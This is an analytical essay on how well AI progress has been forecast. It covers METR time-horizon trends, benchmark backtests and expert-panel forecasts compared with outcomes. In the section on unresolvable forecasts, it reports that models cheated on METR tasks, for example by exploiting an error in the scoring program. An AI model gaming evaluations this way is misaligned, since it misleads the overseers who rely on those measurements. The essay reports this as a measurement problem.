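Professional forecasters may still be ahead of AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports on four quarterly contests on Metaculus, in which the professionals led the bots by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, estimates that the best AI systems would score about 31 on a Metaculus scale, compared with 36 for top professionals. That estimate extends a trend line and adds nine months of progress to account for specialized forecasting software.

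None of these results tests a confidence threshold, since ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments both discourage skipping questions. A high rank in either shows that a system is accurate on average, but its confident forecasts could still be unreliable.

### Betting against the market

The forecasting company FutureSearch bets on questions where its AI's forecast differs from the market's. According to the Hindustan Times, its portfolio of $100,000 had grown by 6% since June. FutureSearch selects questions by this disagreement, and the table uses some invented forecasts to compare this policy with a confidence threshold.

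| AI's probability of yes | Market's probability of yes | 80% confidence threshold | Betting when the gap is at least 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Predicts yes | No bet |
| 85% | 60% | Predicts yes | Bets on yes |
| 40% | 20% | Abstains | Bets on yes |

In the last row, the AI bets on yes even though it assigns a higher probability to no. Each dollar buys five contracts at 20 cents, and each contract pays a dollar if the event happens. If the correct probability is 40%, each dollar bet returns $2 on average.

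The bet loses money if the market was right, and a large gap between the AI's probability and the market's can come as easily from the AI's mistake as from the market's. Yang and colleagues tested a related rule that bets one dollar on every market, on whichever side looks cheaper given the model's probability. GPT-5's Brier score was slightly better than the market's (0.184 compared with 0.187), but its bets returned only 94 cents per dollar.

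This can happen with unlikely events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, the market price implies 2% and the model predicts 3%. The model's expected Brier score is worse than the market's by only 0.0003, but a bettor who follows the model buys yes at 2 cents and gets back an average of 50 cents per dollar spent. A disagreement filter is profitable only if the forecaster is more accurate than the market on the questions where they differ, and Dominus found that no ForecastBench entrant reliably beat the market.

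For AI questions without an active market, a forecaster could use a trend line as the baseline instead of a market price, and make a forecast only when expecting a departure from the trend. This forecaster would make no forecasts while progress was steady, which is probably when a forecaster who had to meet a confidence threshold would make the most.

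## Extrapolating the METR time horizon through a change of pace

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known trend line in AI. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate (50% unless stated otherwise), measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The pace of growth seems to have changed in 2024, after being so steady since 2019 that extending the line looked like an easy case for a confident forecast. Nobody seems to have applied a confidence threshold to this trend, so this section infers the effect a threshold would have had from forecasts that people made for other reasons.

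### From task results to a doubling time

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. For most tasks it hires experienced professionals and takes the geometric mean of their times when they succeed. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

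probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A model with a time horizon of 5 hours would then have a 33% chance on a 10-hour task and an 80% chance on a 75-minute task.

The 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's first version. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

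METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the best models' time horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and added that growth might have sped up since 2024. If today's time horizon is *h* and the doubling time is *D* days, the forecast for *d* days ahead is *h* × 2^(*d*/*D*).

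### Three forecasts from the same data

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a new version with 228 tasks instead of 170, and gave doubling times for three fitting periods. The newest model it covered was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, with a time horizon of 320 minutes. The end of 2026 was 402 days after the model's release.

| Data used for the fit | Doubling time | Doublings by the end of 2026 | Forecast |
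|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 days | 2.0 | 22 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 130.8 days | 3.1 | 45 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 88.6 days | 4.5 | 124 hours |

The highest forecast is 5.6 times the lowest, a wider spread than the uncertainty around any single fit. METR's confidence interval for the middle doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of 30 to 72 hours. For the longest period, METR's interval with the old tasks was 162 to 223 days, which gives 19 to 30 hours. A forecaster who used that interval would have looked precise but excluded both of the other forecasts. The starting point is also uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, which alone gives a range of 24 to 102 hours on the middle trend.

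The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old tasks, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes and the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which gives a forecast of 26 hours instead of 45. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the trend line became steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and that it is therefore measuring a slightly different trend.

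METR fits its curve by assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

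That may affect the steepest forecast. On METR's new tasks, the time horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). It doubled roughly every 80 days, and much of the increase was in the easy range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the doubling time was about 113 days, which would give 63 hours at the end of 2026. Estimates from two models are rough, but these suggest that the 124-hour forecast is partly extrapolated from a range that was unusually easy to cross.

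A forecaster could abstain when trends fitted to different periods disagree, much like El-Yaniv and Wiener's forecaster who answers only where all the rules that fit the past agree. All three trends put the time horizon above 16 hours at the end of 2026, so this forecaster would publish that claim. They disagree about whether it would pass 40 hours, so the forecaster would make no claim about that. The trends differ less over a shorter period, giving about 7, 8 and 10 hours after 75 days. But all three assume that growth stays exponential, so they could all be wrong if it suddenly stopped.

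### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published a prediction of the METR time horizon at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains how she arrived at it. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours. The faster recent growth may have been a real change, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40.

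An 80% confidence threshold would have just barely allowed her to publish the claim that the time horizon would stay below 40 hours. By 5 March she no longer believed it. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. If the upper half of her January distribution was bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, she had given that outcome about a 1% chance.

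The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence by itself. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes what all three of METR's trends predicted for that date. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. Cotra didn't take the number literally either, and put more weight on the tasks themselves. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also done some very precisely specified jobs, such as writing a compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

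Her January forecast may still prove the better one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated in November 2026 that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities, not from task results. If the figure refers to a 50% success rate, it is within Cotra's January range and far below her March guess.

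METR also published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer tasks and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Progress is weaker where success depends on judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even with these longer tasks, a result for the end of 2026 would come from a different set of tasks than the one Cotra had in mind in January.

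### How long it took to notice the break

Cotra's uncertainty about the faster trend came almost two years after it had probably begun. The best evidence for the date comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that

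score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Models that never took the same test can therefore still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

Ho and colleagues then fitted two joined straight lines to the capabilities of the best models and let the data determine where the lines meet, which was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. Their formula for converting capability into time horizon gives doubling times of about 195 days before the change and 100 days after, close to METR's 196.5 days for the whole period and 88.6 days since 2024. The formula was fitted to METR's data, so these doubling times aren't independent of METR's, but the size and date of the change come from a much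 wider set of tests.

The change may still be limited to some kinds of tasks. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It found none on a fourth test, WeirdML V2, but that test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

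A forecaster who judged confidence by the trend's past fit would have stayed confident through the break, because the line had fitted well before April 2024 and a later change in slope doesn't affect past errors. After a year, a forecast using the old slope would have been 0.34 units too low, which is a time horizon 3.5 times too short by the conversion formula. Adaptive intervals would have widened only after outcomes had started to fall outside them.

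A forecaster who refitted the line in September 2024, five months after the break, would still have underestimated progress over the following year. Ho and colleagues say the error would have been slight, and that they chose September because it was about the worst possible time to forecast, just before OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models became the leading models.

People recognized the change slowly. METR's first paper raised the possibility in March 2025, eleven months after the break. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which makes 2024 look almost normal. Ho and colleagues did not date the break to April 2024 until the end of 2025. A quarterly forecaster could have made four to six confident forecasts on the old slope before having good reason to drop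 it.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test an automatic alarm that went off when the second slope was at least twice the first. With moderate noise, the alarm caught a real doubling of speed within two to three months if all models sped up. But it also went off in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Someone who stopped forecasting at every alarm would therefore skip many forecasts while the trend was steady. On the real data, the second slope was 1.95 times the first, just below the threshold, so the alarm would not have gone off even with more than a year and a half of data after the break.

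The trend may have broken a second time in October 2025. In a study of Anthropic's internal work published in November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Discussing the study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone and becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. An outside forecaster would not have had data on those models, however good the method.

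The cause of the speed-up is also disputed, which matters for extending the new trend. METR thinks AI-assisted research probably explains most of it. Naam counters that much of it was Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. A trend that depends on ever faster spending could slow down when spending growth slows.

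### Backtests on past benchmark scores

Researchers can test a forecasting method without waiting for new results by hiding recent data and checking whether the method would have predicted them. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then tested how well each method predicted scores on six benchmarks for the second, third and fourth groups, each time after fitting it to all the earlier groups.

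The first test compared four ways of predicting a model's score on one benchmark. The typical error is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Information used | Typical error |
|---|---|
| General capability, from scores on the other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Elo rating, from users' choices between pairs of answers | 8.0 |
| Amount of computing power used in training | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

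The error of 6.8 points came from a method that needs the new model's scores on other benchmarks, which a forecaster doesn't have yet. Pimpale and colleagues therefore also tested forecasts that start from the release date, use it to predict general capability or Elo, and then predict the benchmark score from that. For the best models of their time, the errors were 8.2 points with general capability, 9.5 with Elo, and 12.5 when the score was predicted directly from the date. Few models were at the frontier, so these numbers are noisy.

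The backtest is a weak test of forecasting through a change of pace. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and a forecaster can miss a change in the trend and still be nearly right two months later. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods. They also warn that almost all the AI models they studied predate reasoning models, so progress might be faster than they predicted.

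They forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in January 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Unless a better result appeared by January, the forecast was about 6 points too high. That error is ordinary by the standard of the backtest and in the opposite direction from the warning.

But Pimpale and colleagues also forecast 54% for models with a simple set of tools and instructions. The two forecasts differ by 33 points, several times the typical error in the backtest. The gap was similar for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33% in their simple set-up and 62.2% in the best public one. Anyone who checks such a forecast therefore has to know which set-up it was for.

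These forecasts came with very different levels of confidence.

| Benchmark | Target | Central estimate for the best agents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | Level of a human expert | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

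The RE-Bench forecast uses the simple set-up because no public results existed for a better one. Publishing only intervals shorter than two years would keep the SWE-bench forecast but drop the other two, including the AI research forecast that governments would probably want most.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

A forecast about the time horizon also needs a measurement to check it against. METR can estimate the 50% point precisely only if it has enough tasks that a model fails. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results set almost no upper limit on the estimate, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours. Long tasks are also the hardest to time. Of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more in the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

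On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its plot and noted that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. All three trends in January had implied that the frontier would pass 16 hours in April, June or October, depending on the fitting period. Cotra had put more than three quarters of the probability in her forecast above that limit. In March she wrote that METR might struggle to create tasks that could measure the true time horizon at the end of the year.

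The problem got worse when models cheated on the tasks, for instance by exploiting an error in the scoring program. METR looks for such runs and rescores them by hand. The time horizon is lower if it counts them as failures than if it counts them as successes. In June 2026 METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. The first is below Cotra's January range and the other two are above it, so her forecast could be judged too high or much too low depending on which figure is used.

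Unresolvable forecasts distort a forecaster's record because they aren't a random sample. Suppose one person had predicted a time horizon below 16 hours at the end of 2026 and another had predicted more than 100. METR's tasks could have shown whether the first person was right or wrong, but they could not have shown that the second was right. Dropping the unresolved forecasts would therefore deny credit to people who correctly expected very fast progress. Metaculus questions that can resolve early have the opposite bias, since early results favor optimists.

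The published measurements are selective too. METR releases a time horizon only when it is confident in the estimate, and it doesn't have the capacity to test every model. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published time horizon. If METR withholds estimates more often for the strongest models, because they are the hardest to measure, a line through the published points will rise too slowly.

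A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by choosing a different question. A claim that the time horizon will exceed 16 hours needs only a lower bound, which METR's tasks can still support. The forecaster can also require a higher success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. Naam puts the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. On the trend since 2023, it would reach 16 hours after two more doublings, or almost nine months. But METR says that measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

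METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks. These raise the ceiling on the time horizons that can be measured, but as in January, they also change the scale. Forecasters should state in advance which version of the tasks, success rate and treatment of cheating they are using. Otherwise, people can choose among several defensible answers afterwards.

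A well-defined forecast of METR's time horizon can still be a poor guide to what AI does at work. Naam compares time horizons inferred from capability indices with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own research tasks. The tasks that AI completed with 80% success took people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the inferred time horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward correction for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Some of the gap is expected because METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's researchers already know their projects. That difference had been estimated at up to tenfold, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

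## Expert panels and the forecasts they got wrong

People who forecast AI can weigh evidence that a trend line leaves out, and they can say how sure they are. If enough of them do so on the same questions, researchers can compare the confident forecasts with the hesitant ones. Two large surveys have collected the data needed, but nobody seems to have published the comparison. The idea that a confidence threshold would make panel forecasts of AI more accurate is therefore untested, and the forecasts that have already proved right or wrong offer only indirect evidence.

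### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys. In all, 339 experts completed at least one: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It pays participants and awards prizes for accuracy.

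Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement highly concerned with AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the main results hardly changed.

Panelists answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. When forecasting a quantity, they usually give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and the outer two form a 50% prediction interval. The experts' median answers for these three percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28% for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030.

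A government office could publish such a panel's forecast only when individual experts give narrow intervals, or only when their central estimates agree. Murphy and colleagues found that the experts' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total variation in their forecasts and disagreement between them for 51%. An office that checked only for agreement would miss about half of the uncertainty.

### Forecasts and outcomes so far

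Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares his own and other people's forecasts with what happened. The panel forecasts in the table are experts' medians unless marked otherwise.

| Question | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 75% by 2030 | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
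| Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, Hard (programming) | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 23% by end of 2026 | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| US work assisted by AI | About 4% at end of 2025 (most forecasters) | Interval contained the outcome | 5.7% |

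Nearly everything moved faster than the panel expected, but several of these outcomes need a caveat.

Todd gives a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, which agrees with Epoch AI's 40.7%. The September 2026 score is harder to compare with the forecast because Epoch AI published a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Corrections can raise scores without any progress in AI, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. Still, the corrections seem unlikely to account for most of a rise from 40% to 94%.

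The LiveCodeBench result comes from a very small test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025, soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the post that this was 5 problems out of 15, and that each of the four leading models at the time of the survey had solved one. The experts' 14% was therefore a forecast of about two problems. If the 15 problems were a random sample of similar ones, five correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate from 15% to 58%. The problem set also changes over time, though the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher regardless of scores on later sets. Todd reports 53% for the end of 2025, which doesn't match the institute's figure, but the experts' forecast for 2026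 was too low by either number.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the most recent forecast, which is of time horizons. Its survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, when the longest measured 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. To pass the experts' median, the horizon then had to grow only another 10% in more than seven months. Naam's figure of 4 hours for the same model would already exceed that median.

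Todd's revenue total fits two press reports from August 2026. In *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, Reuters cited one unnamed source, and The Business Times put OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion. The definition has stayed the same in this case, and the forecast was plainly too low.

Panelists may have overestimated the growth in generative AI use at work, even though their work-hours forecast was too low. The institute had told them that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in November 2024, so anyone who forecast 4% was predicting that use would double. That 2% figure came from economists who later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised midpoint, use grew by only 39%.

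The first results favor people who expected fast progress, as with Metaculus questions that can resolve early. A score of 94% in 2026 proves that a forecast of 75% for 2030 was too low, but no 2030 forecast can be proven too high yet. Questions that were due at the end of 2025 avoid this problem.

### Interval hit rates for 2025

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, ran a survey asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, most of whom AI Digest had recruited through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group probably leaned towards expecting fast progress. Respondents could add an 80% prediction interval to each forecast, and roughly a third did.

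| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Interval hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
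| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Across all 906 intervals, the hit rate was about 77%, which is close to the intended 80% and much better than Brier's rain forecaster managed. The rate was 81% on the benchmarks but only 65% on the two questions about the wider world. A threshold on stated confidence can't correct for this difference, because every interval in the table has a stated confidence of 80%.

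Some of these outcomes are also uncertain. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, so the hit rate may be based on the older number. OSWorld also changes continuously, and an update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect partly by luck. Some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top score from 2% to about 25%, and others answered afterwards. The median was about 30% too low in the first group and about 10% too high in the second. Part of the second error may come from a difference in who ran the tests. OpenAI measured the 25% itself, but the question was settled by Epoch AI's tests, which gave o3 at most 18.7%.

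The AI Digest data could show whether confident forecasters did better. A researcher would sort the intervals on each question by width and compare the errors of the central estimates in the narrow and wide halves. Comparing hit rates wouldn't be enough, because a wide interval contains more outcomes even if the forecaster knows nothing. LEAP would allow the same test on more questions, but Murphy and colleagues left the analysis of individual interval widths to future work. Todd reports that three of his five forecasts fell within his intervals and that the other two were much too slow, but five forecasts are too few to draw conclusions about width.

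Even the full test would score the survey's 906 intervals against only seven outcomes, so it would have less data than it seems to. For example, all 130 Cybench intervals depend on the same outcome.

### Confident that it wouldn't happen

Yes-or-no questions come closer to testing a confidence threshold, and the confident forecasters did badly on them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to AI progress that later occurred.

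| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

With an 80% confidence threshold, the superforecasters would have published a confident no on three of these four questions, and the domain experts on one. All four of those answers would have been wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody chose the scores for the three benchmarks in advance, and people looking back naturally pick out surprising results. The Olympiad question doesn't have this weakness, and both groups were most confident about it.

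A newer example is a forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems of which mathematicians had solved one. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2030. A quarter of the experts gave 10% or less, and a quarter 50% or more. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd thinks it's probably right but notes that formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds, at least a quarter of the experts would have passed an 80% confidence threshold with the wrong answer, and at most a quarter with the right one.

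AI researchers had expected an even longer wait. In a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, more than 1,000 authors from top conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving such a problem. This may not have been a confident error, because someone whose median is 2054 might still have given a 15% chance to 2026, and the median alone can't show whether they did.

### Forecasts that were too fast

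Forecasters who expected rapid progress have also made confident mistakes. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and then becoming superintelligent within about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the changes predicted for one year take about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

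Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the result depends on some choices. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, while the average over individual predictions is 75% and the median prediction is 84%. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind. The scenario had 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%.

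Three forecasts overshot on SWE-bench Verified, including the AI Digest median of 88% for the end of 2025 and Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87% for January 2026. Epoch AI found this puzzling and doubted that faulty problems were the reason, but a later audit suggests that they were. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those are about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved everything correctly might have scored only 84%, and the forecasters may have overshot because of the faulty tests rather than because they misjudged the models.

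Company executives, who have products to sell and money to raise, tend to name early dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, counts one hit among five settled predictions. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five well-known predictions are a poor sample, because people remember the bold ones. Todd is less critical, saying that what executives expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Neither assessment helps evaluate a confidence threshold, since most of these predictions gave a date but no probability.

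The participants in the 2022 tournament expected far more progress in green technology than occurred. The experts' median forecast was that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. So their errors on AI don't reflect a general reluctance to believe in new technology.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

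Many of these misses probably have the same cause, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated early gains on benchmarks, where going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Anyone who shared those two assumptions would have forecast too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons at once.

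How strongly the four results from the 2022 tournament count against the superforecasters depends on how closely the results are related. If the superforecasters had been well calibrated, each result would have had about a 20% chance of landing in the top fifth of their expectations. If the results were unrelated, the chance of all four doing so would be 0.16%, which would be strong evidence that they were poorly calibrated. That chance rises to about 20% if a single trend drove all four, and the misses could then easily be bad luck. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how strong the relationship is.

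Adding forecasters doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each person's error has one part that everybody shares and one part of their own, and the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance. Averaging *n* forecasts cancels the individual parts but leaves the shared one, so the panel is worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. If ρ is one half, a panel of 339 is worth two. No panel can be worth more than 1/ρ, however large it gets. Averaging still helps with the individual part, and in the 2022 tournament the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. Even so, it didn't clearly beat an algorithm that just extended the current trend.

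Shared assumptions can also create false confidence. Suppose three forecasters start from even odds, and each has evidence that makes it four times as likely that the time horizon will pass some level this year. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 64 to 1, or 98%. If they all rely on the same METR chart, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%. An office with a 95% threshold would wrongly accept this forecast if it treated their agreement as confirmation. Forecasters will also agree more closely when the chart is more widely known.

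*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, notes that expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence, but warn that all the methods have serious limitations. The independence is doubtful, since the experts and the traders follow the same news about the same models. The report also points out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration. The forecasts are still unsettled. The AI Impacts median for machines outperforming humans at every task, for example, moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between surveys only a year apart.

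### Did forecasters learn from 2025?

Todd replies that the errors date from a period when the trend was unclear. He says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards. If other forecasters did the same, a panel's recent confidence might deserve more trust than its record suggests.

The LEAP forecast from spring 2026 allows a rough test. The survey opened 255 days before the end of the year, when the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The table extrapolates from there using METR's three doubling times, assuming that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one.

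| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2019 | 3.7 hours |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 11 hours |
| Median LEAP expert | 3.4 hours |
| Todd | 6 hours |

The median expert's forecast was slightly below even the slowest of the three trends, two years after progress had sped up. Todd's forecast matches the trend since 2023, so he seems to have taken the speedup into account, unlike the panel.

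The panel's longer-range forecasts were even more cautious. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80% time horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of two and a half to just over three years, compared with about seven months for the rest of 2026. Medians from two separate questions may not be as consistent as one person's forecasts would be, but the experts evidently expected growth to slow sharply soon.

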